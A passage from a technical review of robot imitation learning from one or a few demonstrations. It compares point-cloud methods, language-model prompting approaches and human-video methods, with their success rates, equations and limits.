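Adding a task to MT3 requires a new demonstration but no further training. The team recorded 1,000 tasks in 17 hours, with one demonstration each, saving time by recording only the part where the robot interacts with the object. They ran two attempts per task, with 5 to 20 distractor objects and with objects rotated by up to 45 degrees. MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of attempts with the recorded objects. It succeeded in 68% of attempts on another 100 tasks, which used new objects from familiar categories.

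The 68% measures reuse of a library more than adaptation of a single demonstration. For example, the library had ten recordings of putting a teabag into a mug, so a new mug could be matched with the most similar one. The ten-point gap is also only a rough measure of how much new objects reduce performance, because the two sets contained different mixes of skills.

MT3 did best on tasks where small errors rarely matter, with success above 80% for wiping, stirring, placing and grasping. It did worse when a small feature determined the movement. The pose estimator mostly fits the overall shape, so it could fail to match a kettle's spout and get the kettle's orientation wrong by 180 degrees. On a new cash register, it aligned the register as a whole but not the card slot. MT3 also can't blend recordings, so it has to replay one demonstrated movement even when the right one lies between two.

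About two thirds of the failures on recorded tasks came from choosing the wrong recording, isolating the object badly or misjudging its pose, so better perception should help a lot, even with plain replay. In a smaller comparison on 20 tasks, MT3 with three demonstrations per task beat a behaviour-cloning policy trained on 50 per task. But the cloning policy improved faster with more data, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake MT3 eventually.

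### Warping the shape, part by part

Warping lets the reference shape stretch. Biza, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Imitation Learning via Interaction Warping*, use a model of how objects within a category vary. The basic equation is

Y = X + Wv

where X holds the points of a reference mug, Y holds the points of the new one, v is a short list of numbers describing its shape, and W specifies how far each point moves as those numbers change. Software learns W from a few example mugs. It then searches for the v and the pose that best fit the new mug's partial point cloud.

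In the earlier example, suppose v is a single number and the handle moves outwards by 1 centimetre for each unit of v. If the best fit is v = 2.5, a point on the handle moves from 6 to 8.5 centimetres from the centre, which is correct.

To hang a mug on a rack, the method marks pairs of points that were close together at the end of the demonstration, such as the inside of the handle and the top of a peg. It then warps the shapes of the demonstrated mug and rack to match the new ones, moving the marked points with them, and finds the placement that best brings the pairs back together.

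A model of the whole mug can fit unfamiliar proportions poorly. If wide mugs always had large handles in the examples, the same number may control both, in which case the model cannot fit a wide mug with a small handle. *One-Shot Cross-Geometry Skill Transfer through Part Decomposition* (Thompson, Biza and Konidaris, 2026) fits each part separately. The method then tries different combinations of part relationships and keeps the one that best reproduces the demonstrated placement. When the task is to hold a teapot ready to pour, for example, the spout's position relative to the cup may matter while the lid's does not.

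Each method received one demonstration per task on a real robot:

| Task | Whole-object warping | Part-by-part warping |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on rack | 11 of 27 | 23 of 27 |
| Bowl on mug | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Teapot in position to pour into a mug | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Watering can in position to pour into a mug | Not tested | 6 of 9 |

Every trial within a task used a different pair of objects, so the mug result is stronger evidence about new shapes than 27 attempts with the same mug would be. In simulation, where each method had five example shapes, splitting the objects into parts raised success from 64% to 78% with the mug and rack and from 79% to 84% with the bowl and mug.

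The method transferred the movement to a new category by treating watering cans as teapots. But Thompson and colleagues specified which parts of the two objects correspond, and finding these correspondences is a large part of the problem. The robot also stopped at the pose from which it could pour. Most failures with the mugs and rack involved thin handles, which produced too few depth readings for a good fit.

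### Instant Policy: a trained policy for point clouds

*Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2024) keeps the 3D geometry but trains a network to predict the movement. The network turns each moment into a graph, a set of points joined by links. Sixteen points represent the objects and carry learned descriptions of the surface near them, while six points represent the gripper. The links record relative positions, such as how far a handle is from a gripper finger. The complete graph contains ten moments from each demonstration, the current scene and eight future gripper poses that the network must predict.

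Like the Behavior Prompting Policy, it predicts them by diffusion, here starting from random gripper poses. In each round, the network proposes a shift for every gripper point, and the software finds the rigid motion T that best fits all the shifts:

T = argmin Σ_i ‖p_i^after − T p_i^before‖²

Here p_i^before and p_i^after are the positions of gripper point i before and after its proposed shift. This step is needed because six independent shifts could stretch the gripper, and a real gripper can't stretch. After a few rounds, the poses give a sequence of small movements, each of at most 1 centimetre and 3 degrees, plus commands to open or close the gripper.

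Vosylius and Johns trained the network on about 700,000 pseudo-demonstrations, the recordings simulated without physics that SynthICL later adapted. Recordings of the same task always used the same objects in different positions, so the training covered transferring a demonstrated movement to a new layout but not to an object of a new shape.

In the main tests, the policy received two demonstrations per task. Its success rate averaged 71% on 24 tasks from RLBench, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. Further training on 20 demonstrations for each of 12 of these tasks raised success to 97% on those 12 and 82% on the other 12. After extra training on real recordings of five other tasks, the policy succeeded in 88.75% of attempts across 16 real tasks, with ten attempts at each. The best of three other network designs trained on the same data succeeded in 40.63%.

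A separate experiment tested the robot on new shapes. Each demonstration used a different object, and the robot then had to handle two new objects from the same category, with five attempts at each.

| Demonstrations | Open box | Fold in half | Mug on plate | Unplug charger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 40% |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 52.5% |
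| 3 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 85% |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 90% |

The variety of shapes probably mattered more than the number of recordings. In simulation, where the demonstrated and test objects were the same, a third or fourth demonstration made almost no difference. The network may have combined several examples to work out which features mattered, or it may have followed the most similar one. Vosylius and Johns caution that the policy succeeded at the mug task mainly because the task tolerates error. With one demonstration, the policy sometimes copied the original motion without achieving the result.

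### MatchingPolicy: finding the match before the movement

She, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MatchingPolicy*, argue that finding corresponding parts and adapting the movement are too much for one network to learn from limited robot data. They leave the matching to existing vision models, which have trained on far more images, and train a policy only for the movement. The system works in five steps:

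1. Segmentation software isolates each object in the first images of the demonstration and of the new scene. A vision model then gives every pixel a descriptor, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar parts.
2. The system pairs each chosen pixel in one image with the pixel in the other that has the most similar descriptor.
3. A point tracker follows these pixels through the demonstration and the live attempt.
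4. Depth readings and the known camera positions convert the pixels into 3D points. The system discards any that are hidden or have no depth reading.
5. The policy receives 16 well-matched points, spread over the objects, and predicts the gripper's movement by diffusion.

For a pixel u in image a, the match in image b is

v* = argmax_v F_a(u)·F_b(v)

where F gives the descriptor, scaled to length one, and v ranges over the pixels of the corresponding object. Suppose the demonstrated handle has the descriptor (0.8, 0.6). On the new mug, the handle has (0.6, 0.8), the rim (1, 0) and the base (−0.6, 0.8). The products are 0.96, 0.8 and 0, so the handle is the match even though its descriptor isn't identical.

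The policy is a graph network much like Instant Policy, but it links each point to its counterpart in the demonstration. It also receives a description of the surface around each point, but no images. It was trained on more than 150,000 simulated trajectories in 15,000 sets. Each set used the same objects, so the simulator could supply exact matches between points. Like Instant Policy, the network was never trained on pairs of different objects. Such training is unnecessary if the vision model finds the right points, because a wider mug then gives the network the same kind of input as the original, with some points further apart.

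The simulated tests covered 36 RLBench tasks in three groups of 12. Data from one group could be used for extra training. The other two groups contained tasks absent from that data, one with similar kinds of interaction and the other with unfamiliar kinds.

| Tasks | Instant Policy | Instant Policy, extra training | MatchingPolicy | MatchingPolicy, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for extra training | 79% | 97% | 92% | 99% |
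| Similar interactions | 60% | 82% | 83% | 86% |
| Unfamiliar interactions | Not tested | 0% | 72% | 73% |

MatchingPolicy had an advantage in these tests because the simulator gave it the true matches. The scores therefore show how well it moves when the matching is perfect. Obtaining those matches also relies on having the same 3D object model in both scenes, so the tests provide little evidence about new shapes.

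The real-world tests used the vision model's matches and one demonstration per task. Small pose changes rotated the objects by up to 30 degrees and large ones by 90 to 150 degrees, and both also moved the objects by 3 to 5 centimetres. The new-shape test used different objects with small pose changes.

| Test | Policy | Pour water | Put on lid | Open box | Cut egg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
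| Small pose changes | Instant Policy | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Small pose changes | MatchingPolicy | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 77.5% |
| Large pose changes | Instant Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Large pose changes | MatchingPolicy | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 65% |
| New shapes | Instant Policy | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10% |
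| New shapes | MatchingPolicy | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 72.5% |

MatchingPolicy had only two fewer successes out of 40 with new shapes than with the original objects. The true drop could be larger, because samples of this size give wide confidence intervals. The success criteria were also fairly lenient in some tasks. Pouring counted as a success if the spout was above the cup and the teapot had tilted by at least 15 degrees, and a lid had to cover only 60% of the opening.

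In one example, the robot put a lid on a teapot after a demonstration with a pot. This is a useful case of transfer to a new category because nobody specified which parts of the pot and teapot corresponded. But She and colleagues present it as an illustration and give no success rate. The two tasks are also similar, since a lid does the same job on both objects and the robot moves it in much the same way.

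In another example, two demonstrations of pouring differed only in how the gripper held the teapot, and the robot copied whichever grasp it was shown. This is probably because, within each set of training trajectories, the gripper had the same position relative to the object at key moments, which avoids the mixed grasps that Patel and colleagues warned about.

Much of MatchingPolicy's success comes from how it matches the two scenes. Before matching pixels, it finds the cameras with the most similar views of the scenes. Replacing this with a simpler method that merges the views in 3D before matching lowered success on new shapes from 72.5% to 45%, and with large pose changes from 65% to 20%. How the robot executed its predictions mattered just as much on new shapes. MatchingPolicy carries out half of each predicted movement and uses the other half as the starting point for its next prediction.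 When it discarded the second half and predicted afresh, success on new shapes also fell to 45%.

### Why did Instant Policy do so badly in the retest?

In the retest, Instant Policy succeeded in 22.5% of trials with small pose changes, far below the 88.75% that Vosylius and Johns measured. The two sets of tests used different tasks, but results also differed widely on the most similar one, opening a box, with eight successes in ten in the original tests and none in ten in the retest. Qian and colleagues measured 72.5% for the released version, which is closer to the original result, using a different robot arm and one demonstration per task. Their team includes Johns, so it had more experience with the system than most.

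Training limits probably explain the 0% result with large pose changes. Vosylius and Johns rotated objects by at most 60 degrees either way in their simulated tests, to match the training data, while the retest used rotations of 90 to 150 degrees. In the lid task, She and colleagues found that Instant Policy grasped the pot instead of the lid. The policy receives no colour or other information about what an object is, which makes this kind of mistake more likely. Qian and colleagues found a similar weakness when the policy had to tell apart cups or bowls that differed mainly in colour. It succeeded in 10 of 20 trials with the cups and 9 of 20 with the bowls.

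Neither limit explains the failures with small pose changes. Using one demonstration instead of two would reduce success, but it lowered success by only 12% in the original simulated tests, and Qian and colleagues also used one demonstration. The extra training on real recordings may have mattered more, because it helped the network handle noisy point clouds from Vosylius and Johns' own cameras. Vosylius and Johns also found the policy sensitive to jerky demonstrations and to segmentation errors, which were the most common cause of failure in their real tests. A serious calibration error seems a less likely cause, since MatchingPolicy worked with the same cameras.

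The 0% result in simulation is also suspicious. Instant Policy scored 0% or 1% on each of the 12 tasks with unfamiliar interactions. One of these was closing a drawer, which it did in 18 of 20 real-world attempts in tests by Qian et al. Vosylius and Johns had changed the standard RLBench setup by limiting rotations and leaving out demonstrations with roundabout paths, but She et al. don't mention making either change. They suggest instead that Instant Policy relies too heavily on object geometry to work out the task when the interaction is unfamiliar. That could lower its scores, but it doesn't easily explain near-total failure on every task.

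The retest therefore gives a poor estimate of how much Instant Policy loses on new shapes, because it had already failed every attempt at three of the four tasks with the demonstrated objects. On the lid task, the only one that allows a comparison, Instant Policy fell from nine successes to four, and MatchingPolicy from eight to six. Four in ten is also the 40% average that Vosylius and Johns reported for new shapes after one demonstration. MatchingPolicy may well be better at this kind of transfer, but the gap between 72.5% and 10% probably exaggerates its advantage.

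*From perception to action* describes how other users got Instant Policy to work on a Franka arm for pick-and-place tasks, where it adapted to different demonstrations and object positions. To do this, they had to build a segmentation system and a way to create training images for it.

### What the geometry costs

All four systems depend on equipment and preparation that a policy using ordinary camera images can partly avoid.

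| System | Depth cameras in the real tests | What the system needs in advance | Limits on the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT3 | One, calibrated | Name of the skill and object | One interaction per recording; held objects must sit in the gripper as they did before |
| Part-by-part warping | Four | Object category, list of parts, 5 to 10 example shapes per part | Rigid objects moved to a final pose |
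| Instant Policy | Two | Segmented objects | Short tasks; no collision avoidance; limited precision |
| MatchingPolicy | Three, calibrated, around the scene | Segmented objects | Short tasks; too slow for fast-changing scenes |

Segmentation can require human work beyond giving the single demonstration. Thompson and colleagues marked two to five points on each part in an image of the demonstration. They marked more points by hand in 8 of the 27 mug trials and all 9 watering-can trials, because the automatic segmentation of the new objects was poor. Even SynthICL, which avoids depth cameras and precise calibration, relies on segmentation.

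Accurate geometry is also not enough for soft objects. Dreczkowski and colleagues found that MT3 often failed to put a book into a backpack, because the robot had to lift the flap with the book and different flaps responded differently. Two backpacks can look alike but need different movements because their fabric differs in stiffness, which the robot could not learn from a better point cloud or a better match between their parts.

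## Can existing language, vision and robot models learn from demonstrations in their input?

Because language models can learn in context, a demonstration can serve as a prompt for a general-purpose model once it is converted into, for example, written coordinates or still images. This avoids the paired robot recordings that most of the policies described so far needed for training, but these methods can require a depth camera or a simulator, or take 15 minutes to pick up a notebook.

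### Keypoint Action Tokens: a demonstration as a list of numbers

Di Palo and Johns (2024), in *Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics*, used GPT-4 Turbo as a robot policy. Their method has four steps:

1. A camera above the table takes one picture before each demonstration. A vision model finds ten small patches that recur across the pictures, such as the handle of a mug, and depth readings turn them into 3D points.
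2. A person guides the arm through the task. The system records the gripper's pose four times a second and writes each pose as three points fixed to the gripper, plus a 0 for open or a 1 for closed.
3. The prompt lists the object points and gripper movements from every demonstration, followed by the object points in the new scene.
4. GPT-4 Turbo continues the list with a new movement, which the robot carries out without taking another picture.

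MatchingPolicy also starts from matched 3D points, but passes them to a network trained on robot movements.

The invented prompt below is simpler than a real one. Each input gives the coordinates of two points on a mug, the handle and the rim, in centimetres. Each output gives four gripper positions, each represented by one point instead of three. The last number shows whether the gripper is closed.

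```
Continue the pattern. Reply only with the OUTPUTS numbers.

INPUTS:  (40, 20, 5) (34, 20, 9)
OUTPUTS: (40, 20, 15, 0) (40, 20, 5, 0) (40, 20, 5, 1) (40, 20, 15, 1)

INPUTS:  (12, 31, 5) (6, 31, 9)
OUTPUTS: (12, 31, 15, 0) (12, 31, 5, 0) (12, 31, 5, 1) (12, 31, 15, 1)

INPUTS:  (25, 44, 7) (17, 44, 12)
OUTPUTS:
```

A good continuation is (25, 44, 17, 0) (25, 44, 7, 0) (25, 44, 7, 1) (25, 44, 17, 1), which moves the gripper above the handle, lowers it, closes it and lifts the mug. But the prompt doesn't fully determine this answer, because both demonstrated handles are 5 centimetres above the table and the new one is at 7. "Go down to 5" fits the examples as well as "go down to the handle". Demonstrations with mugs of different heights would rule out "go down to 5". The real prompt describes the job as continuing a pattern and never mentions robots.

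With ten demonstrations per task, the robot controlled by the language model succeeded in 68% of attempts across nine real tasks, including sweeping, scooping and hanging up a clothes hanger. A diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations succeeded in 10% of attempts when it received images and 59% when it received the 3D points. Most of the advantage over the image-based policy therefore came from the 3D points rather than the language model. Using the language model saved about ten minutes of training per task.

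In six of the nine tasks, half of the attempts used objects absent from the demonstrations, such as plates of a different size. Di Palo and Johns don't report the results of these attempts separately. The robot succeeded in 42 of the 60 attempts at these six tasks. At most 30 of those successes were with familiar objects, so the robot succeeded in at least 12 of the 30 attempts with new objects, and possibly many more.

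### Discarding outliers and revising failures

Given the same prompt several times, a language model occasionally produces a movement quite unlike the others. Oh, Salcedo-Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Instant Policy*, reduced the harm from these outliers. Despite the name, their method builds on Keypoint Action Tokens and not on the Instant Policy network. It requests five movements from GPT-4o and fits a Student's t-distribution to the five values of each coordinate at each moment. The probability of a value a is proportional to

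[1 + (a − μ)² / νσ²]^(−(ν + 1)/2)

where μ is the centre, σ sets the width and ν = 1.5 controls how much the method tolerates outliers. The robot moves to μ. If the five proposals for one coordinate are 19, 20, 20, 21 and 50, their ordinary average is 26, which matches none of them. The fitted μ stays close to 20, because a distant value has little influence on the centre of this distribution.

Across ten simulated and real tasks with ten demonstrations each, the method succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 54% for Keypoint Action Tokens and 64% for a version that combined the five proposals using a normal distribution. All three methods received the same demonstrations, so the improvement came from processing the model's answers better. Four of the tasks included unseen objects, again without separate scores for them. However, the robot closed the cabinet in all ten attempts, including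 those with an unseen cabinet.

Taking the consensus can't help when most proposals contain the same mistake. *SAIL* (Sato, Iwasawa and colleagues, 2026) instead has a vision-language model revise its movements over repeated attempts in a simulator. The model writes a complete movement, the simulator runs it, and the model scores frames from the video by how much of the task is done. The next prompt includes the movement with these scores attached, so the model can keep the parts that worked. A tree search selects which earlier attempt to revise.

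Each prompt also contains a successful movement from the scene that looks most like the current one. This movement comes from a library that starts with one or a few demonstrations and grows whenever the search succeeds in another scene. Sato and colleagues tested six tasks in 20 scenes each, and counted a scene as a success if the search found a movement that worked.

| Method | Simulated attempts per scene | Average success |
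|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 1 | 25% |
| Parallel proposals without feedback | 15 | 51% |
| Search using only the original demonstrations | 15 | 45% |
| Search with only a final score as feedback | 15 | 49% |
| Full method | 15 | 65% |
| Full method | 45 | 73% |

Much of the gain comes from trying 15 times. If the proposals had succeeded independently, at the rates measured for single proposals, about 87% of scenes would have had at least one success. Only 51% did, which suggests that the model often repeats its mistakes in a given scene. Choosing a similar example from the library added 20 points over using only the original demonstrations, but many of those examples came from the system's own successes, so this gain reflects retained experience as well as the initial teaching.

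The physical robot makes only one attempt, after the search finds a movement that works in simulation. It put a block in a bowl in five of six trials. Each trial required a simulated copy of the scene and took almost 11 minutes on average.

### GPT-Policy: watching a demonstration and acting step by step

The newest general-purpose models can process new images of the scene after each movement. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) connects GPT-6 Astra to real two-armed robots through a system called GPT-Policy. At each decision, the model receives the instruction, the current camera images, the joint and gripper positions, and the result of its last request. In the main comparisons, a video demonstration consists of 6 to 14 still frames. The input can also include the gripper poses and commands recorded during the demonstration.

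The model can propose moving either arm to a given pose or through a series of poses, or opening or closing a gripper. It can also request geometric calculations, such as the 3D position of a point visible in two images, and it can mark the task as finished or abandon it.

Before moving, the controller calculates the joint angles along the proposed path. It rejects the request if the gripper would miss the path by more than 2 or 3 millimetres, depending on the robot, or by more than about 1 degree. It also limits joint speed. It does not check for collisions, and the two arms repeatedly hit each other. It also does not check whether the task is complete, so a person has to judge the result.

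| Task | Demonstrated by | No demonstration | Video frames | Frames and recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a towel | Person | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not tested |
| Pick up a notebook | Person | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not tested |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | Robot | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Remove and reinsert a plug | Robot | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 or 0 of 3 |

Cheng and colleagues report two different results for the plug task with recorded actions, with two successes in their results table but none in their text. They also write that recorded actions produced the highest success on both robot-demonstrated tasks, which fits the table better.

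Across the four tasks, the robot succeeded in none of 12 attempts without a demonstration and six of 12 with video frames, though three trials per task are too few to show much about any single task. The model could observe the results and try again in both conditions, so retries alone don't explain the difference. Some of the difference may have come from the written notes that accompanied the frames of the robot demonstrations, such as a description of the left gripper surrounding the bottle while the right arm stays clear.

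Recorded actions could help because they fill in the movement between frames. For the bottle, the prompt contained 13 frames but 205 samples of the recorded actions. In the examples Cheng and colleagues examined, the robot matched the demonstrated gripper angles more closely when it had the recorded actions.

GPT-Policy also succeeded in all 18 attempts at six tasks that used other kinds of context. Two tasks used a picture of the goal, two used a history of the robot's own actions, and two used live interaction with a person. The reported results include no attempts at these tasks without the context, so they don't show how much it helped.

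These robots are slow. With the human video, the notebook task took an average of 67 decisions and 16 minutes, including the failed trial. Cheng and colleagues also don't report any test where the robot had to handle a different object from the one in the demonstration.

### Separating the demonstration from the retries

*Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test in simulation. Its system, RoboDawn, gives a general-purpose model a short list of commands, such as moving the gripper up to 20 centimetres along one axis or turning it by up to 90 degrees. After the model issues commands, it receives new images and a report of what happened, and then issues more.

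Each demonstration is rewritten in the same commands, with images, the robot's state and the physical effect of each step. A vision-language model adds a short written reason for the commands. Every prompt also includes a primer on what the commands do, even when the prompt contains no demonstration of the task.

In the tests on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, the demonstrations came from clean scenes and the test scenes were randomised. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 53.2% of attempts without a demonstration and 73.6% with one. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 47.0% to 62.2%. For comparison, π0.5 scored 46.0% after training on 50 demonstrations of each task.

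Guo and colleagues also varied the number of commands that GPT-6 Astra could use per attempt on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks:

| Demonstrations | Up to 60 commands | Up to 240 commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| One | 31.2% | 47.2% |

One demonstration added 7.5 points under the smaller limit on commands and 11.5 under the larger one, which allowed four times as many. Raising the limit added 12.0 points without a demonstration and 16.0 with one, so it helped slightly more than the demonstration did. Some of the gain from raising the limit probably came from having time to finish long tasks, not only from correcting mistakes. Together, the demonstration and the higher limit added more than the sum of their separate gains.

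This comparison does not show what the model learned from the demonstration. It may have followed the demonstrated steps, used the written reasons, or become better at giving commands. The primer makes the last explanation less likely, and when Gemini had no demonstration, removing the primer lowered its success by only three points. Testing with conflicting demonstrations would help distinguish these explanations.

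The real-robot tests used no task demonstrations. Gemini 3.8 Flash put a block in a basket in nine of ten attempts and stacked blocks in five of ten, but never managed to fold a cloth. The study therefore shows gains from demonstrations only in simulation. Guo and colleagues also don't report separate results for new objects.

### RICL: retraining a robot model to use retrieved examples

Vision-language-action models are much faster than these agents, but ordinary imitation training doesn't teach them to use demonstrations in their input. In *RICL*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) added this ability to π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0 that outputs actions as discrete tokens. They retrained it on 400 demonstrations, 20 for each of 20 mostly simple tasks, with examples from the same task in the input.

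To teach the retrained model a new task, a person records about 20 demonstrations. At each decision, the system compares the current image from one camera with every stored image from that camera and retrieves the four most similar moments. The model receives the images, robot positions and actions from those moments, along with the current observation and a written instruction.

RICL then combines the model's prediction with the action from the closest moment:

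p = e^(−λd) × (retrieved action) + (1 − e^(−λd)) × (model's prediction)

Here d is the distance between the descriptors of the two images and λ is 10. The retrieved action counts as a probability of 1 for each of its tokens. If d is 0.05, the retrieved action gets about 61% of the weight and the model's own prediction gets the rest. A token of the retrieved action that the model alone gave a probability of 20% then has a combined probability of about 69%. If d is 0.3, the retrieved action gets only about 5% of the weight.

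The test tasks used new objects, such as a squeegee and a bagel, and less common versions of familiar ones. Sridhar and colleagues searched DROID's written labels and some of its recordings to check that the new objects and movements did not appear in it.

| Model | No further training | Fine-tuned on the 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST-DROID | 2.5% | 31.67% |
| RICL | 31.25% | 61.67% |

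The two columns are not quite comparable, because the first covers eight tasks, while the fine-tuned models appear to have been tested on only six, without the two in a new kitchen scene. In the second column, RICL almost doubled the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning. The best results came from combining retrieval with fine-tuning.

The 20 demonstrations used the same new object that the robot then had to handle, so these results don't measure transfer from one object to another. RICL also did poorly on movements very different from those the original model could perform, such as a forehand with a tennis racket.

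*When Does Retrieval Help?* (Liu, Köster and colleagues, 2026) later compared ways of choosing RICL's examples on LIBERO. Across 25 tasks, RICL succeeded 40.0% of the time with examples retrieved by image similarity and 26.0% of the time with random examples. Allowing for differences between tasks, the 95% interval for this 14-point gain runs from −0.4 to 28.8 points. Only about 4% of the random examples came from the right task, so much of RICL's performance must come from the written instruction and earlier training.

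Retrieval also worked less well when the robot strayed from the demonstrated path. For images from expert recordings, 87.2% of the retrieved moments came from the right task, compared with 51.8% for images from the robot's own attempts. An example from another task can still help, for instance when both tasks involve lifting groceries into a basket, but it can mislead the robot when the two tasks start the same way and end in different places.

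### Does adding more demonstrations help?

The best number of demonstrations depends on the system. RICL needed at least ten on one task, and with five it began to behave like the original model. Keypoint Action Tokens improved up to about 20, but at 40 a diffusion policy trained on the same 3D points overtook it on some tasks. Di Palo and Johns suspect that GPT-4 Turbo handled very long prompts poorly.

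*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with much longer prompts, containing up to 512 complete expert episodes and one million tokens. The tasks included chess, Atari games, crosswords and controlling a simulated cheetah. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview, o1, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They rarely reached expert performance, and extra demonstrations often had little effect, although some models improved steadily on a few tasks.

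These models are now about two years old, and the closest evidence on newer ones comes from RoboDawn. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.2% with one demonstration, 63.6% with two, 65.4% with four and 62.7% with eight. With 500 attempts per condition, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the results show no clear change after the first demonstration. Guo and colleagues tested at most eight demonstrations, so it is still unknown whether current models could make use of hundreds.

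## Can a video of a person replace a robot demonstration?

GPT-Policy managed some tasks after receiving still frames of a person, whereas most of the other policies need a recording of a robot. Filming a person is quicker and doesn't need a robot, but the video leaves out a lot:

- It contains no robot commands. This can be a serious loss, since ContextFlow relied heavily on the recorded positions and actions. SynthICL did well with images alone, but those images showed a robot gripper.
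- A hand has five fingers and can hold a mug in ways that a two-fingered gripper can't.
- The camera is often in a different place, and there is no view from the robot's wrist.
- People and robots work at different speeds, so the halfway point of the video may not match the halfway point of the robot's attempt.
- The video doesn't record how hard the person pressed, a limit that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, acknowledge for their own method.

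One remedy is to train on human videos paired with robot recordings of the same task. Another is to estimate the hand's position in each frame and treat its movement as the action. A policy can also predict what the robot's own cameras should show next, then infer which actions would produce that view.

### Pairing people with robots

*Vid2Robot* (Jain, Attarian and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy on about 100,000 robot videos and 10,000 human videos. Most training pairs consisted of two robot recordings with the same written task. The others paired a robot recording with a video of a person, who either acted out the instructions from an existing recording or did the same task in the same place as the robot. The policy compares the current view with the video by cross-attention, as the Behavior Prompting Policy later did. Extra training objectives made the representations of matching moments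 and matching tasks more similar. Without them, success fell from 61% to 45%.

Jain and colleagues tested nine tasks on a real robot, with 72 attempts in each condition. They compared their policy with BC-Z, an earlier video-prompted policy that they retrained on the same data.

| Policy | Prompted with a robot video | Prompted with a human video |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Z | 52.6% | 30.6% |
| Vid2Robot | 54.9% | 52.8% |

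For Vid2Robot, a human video worked almost as well as a robot video. But all nine tasks were in the training data, so the video only had to identify a task the robot could already do. In a test on three tasks, the policy still succeeded in 23% of attempts when it received blank frames.

In a harder test, the robot had a different object from the one in the video, although every training pair had shown the same object in both recordings. For example, the video might show a person setting a drinks can upright while the robot had a soft toy or a banana. Vid2Robot succeeded in 34.2% of 120 attempts and BC-Z in 17.5%. Both did equally well at picking things up, which is a plausible guess when an object is within reach. Vid2Robot did better on movements that are harder to guess, such as putting the object in a drawer (54.2% against 29.2%) or knocking it over (29.2% against 0%).

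### Learning from hands alone

Vid2Robot still needed a very large collection of robot data. Shah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MimicDroid*, trained a humanoid robot's policy without any. Their data consisted of play videos, in which a person handles objects freely for 10 to 20 minutes with no set task. The method has four steps:

1. Hand-tracking software estimates the position and orientation of the wrist in each frame, and whether the hand is open or closed. The action at one moment is the hand's pose a moment later. If the wrist is at 20 centimetres and then at 22, the action is "go to 22".
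2. Other software finds short stretches of video with similar images and movements. A person might move bread from a plate to the oven, and later do the same with a bagel.
3. The policy learns to predict the actions in one stretch from the others.
4. At test time, the policy receives one to three videos of a person doing the task. It predicts wrist poses, and a standard calculation turns them into joint angles for the robot.

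MimicDroid's second step can pair recordings of different objects, so the model has had at least some training in relating one object to another. The training data for SynthICL, Instant Policy and MatchingPolicy never included such pairs.

To stop the policy relying on the look of human arms, Shah and colleagues hid random patches of the training images. Without this, average success on the simulated humanoid fell from 43% to 27%. The main tests had three levels of novelty, and the Vid2Robot baseline had the same training videos:

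| Test | Simulation: MimicDroid | Simulation: Vid2Robot | Real robot: MimicDroid | Real robot: Vid2Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and scene | 59% | 41% | 53% | 28% |
| New objects, familiar scene | 44% | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| New objects and new scene | 26% | 11% | 8% | 0% |

Only the real-robot columns test videos of people, because the simulated demonstrations came from a free-floating hand whose movements were available directly from the software. On the real robot, MimicDroid's success rate fell by more than half with new objects and to nearly zero in a new scene. The small amount of training data probably contributed. The real play videos had about 80,000 frames, compared with 320,000 in simulation. Cutting the simulation data to 128,000 frames lowered success with new objects from 45% to 21%.

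MimicDroid's advantage over Vid2Robot suggests that estimated hand movements are useful in a prompt, since Vid2Robot receives only the images. But the real robot had learned motions suited to the hand sizes in its training videos, which led to collisions in clutter. The hardest level also included new movements. The taps in training turned from left to right, but some in the new kitchens moved upwards, and the policy struggled with these even after a demonstration. The videos showed the same new objects that the robot then handled, so these scores don't measure transfer from one object to another.

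### Predicting what the robot should see

HOST converts the video into predicted images from the robot's own cameras. At each decision, it estimates how far through the demonstrated task the robot is, predicts the images for the next part, and then predicts actions that would produce them.

Because the person and the robot move at different speeds, it is hard to choose which robot images the policy should learn to predict. Suppose a person takes one second to reach a mug and the robot takes three. One second into both recordings, the person is ready to lift the mug while the robot is still reaching. HOST's training software therefore matches moments in the two recordings by progress through the task instead of by elapsed time. The policy learns to predict the robot images that match the next frames of the video. Matching by progress differed from matches made by people by an average of 0.6%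 of the task, compared with 7.9% for matching by elapsed time.

HOST averaged 62% success on tasks absent from training when given one human video per task. When Chen and colleagues gave the policy the whole video and trained it in the usual way, to predict a fixed time ahead, success was 21%. Showing it only the relevant part of the video, chosen by progress, raised success to 45%, and also matching the prediction target to the video raised it to 62%. In another comparison, a version that went directly from video to actions scored 34%.

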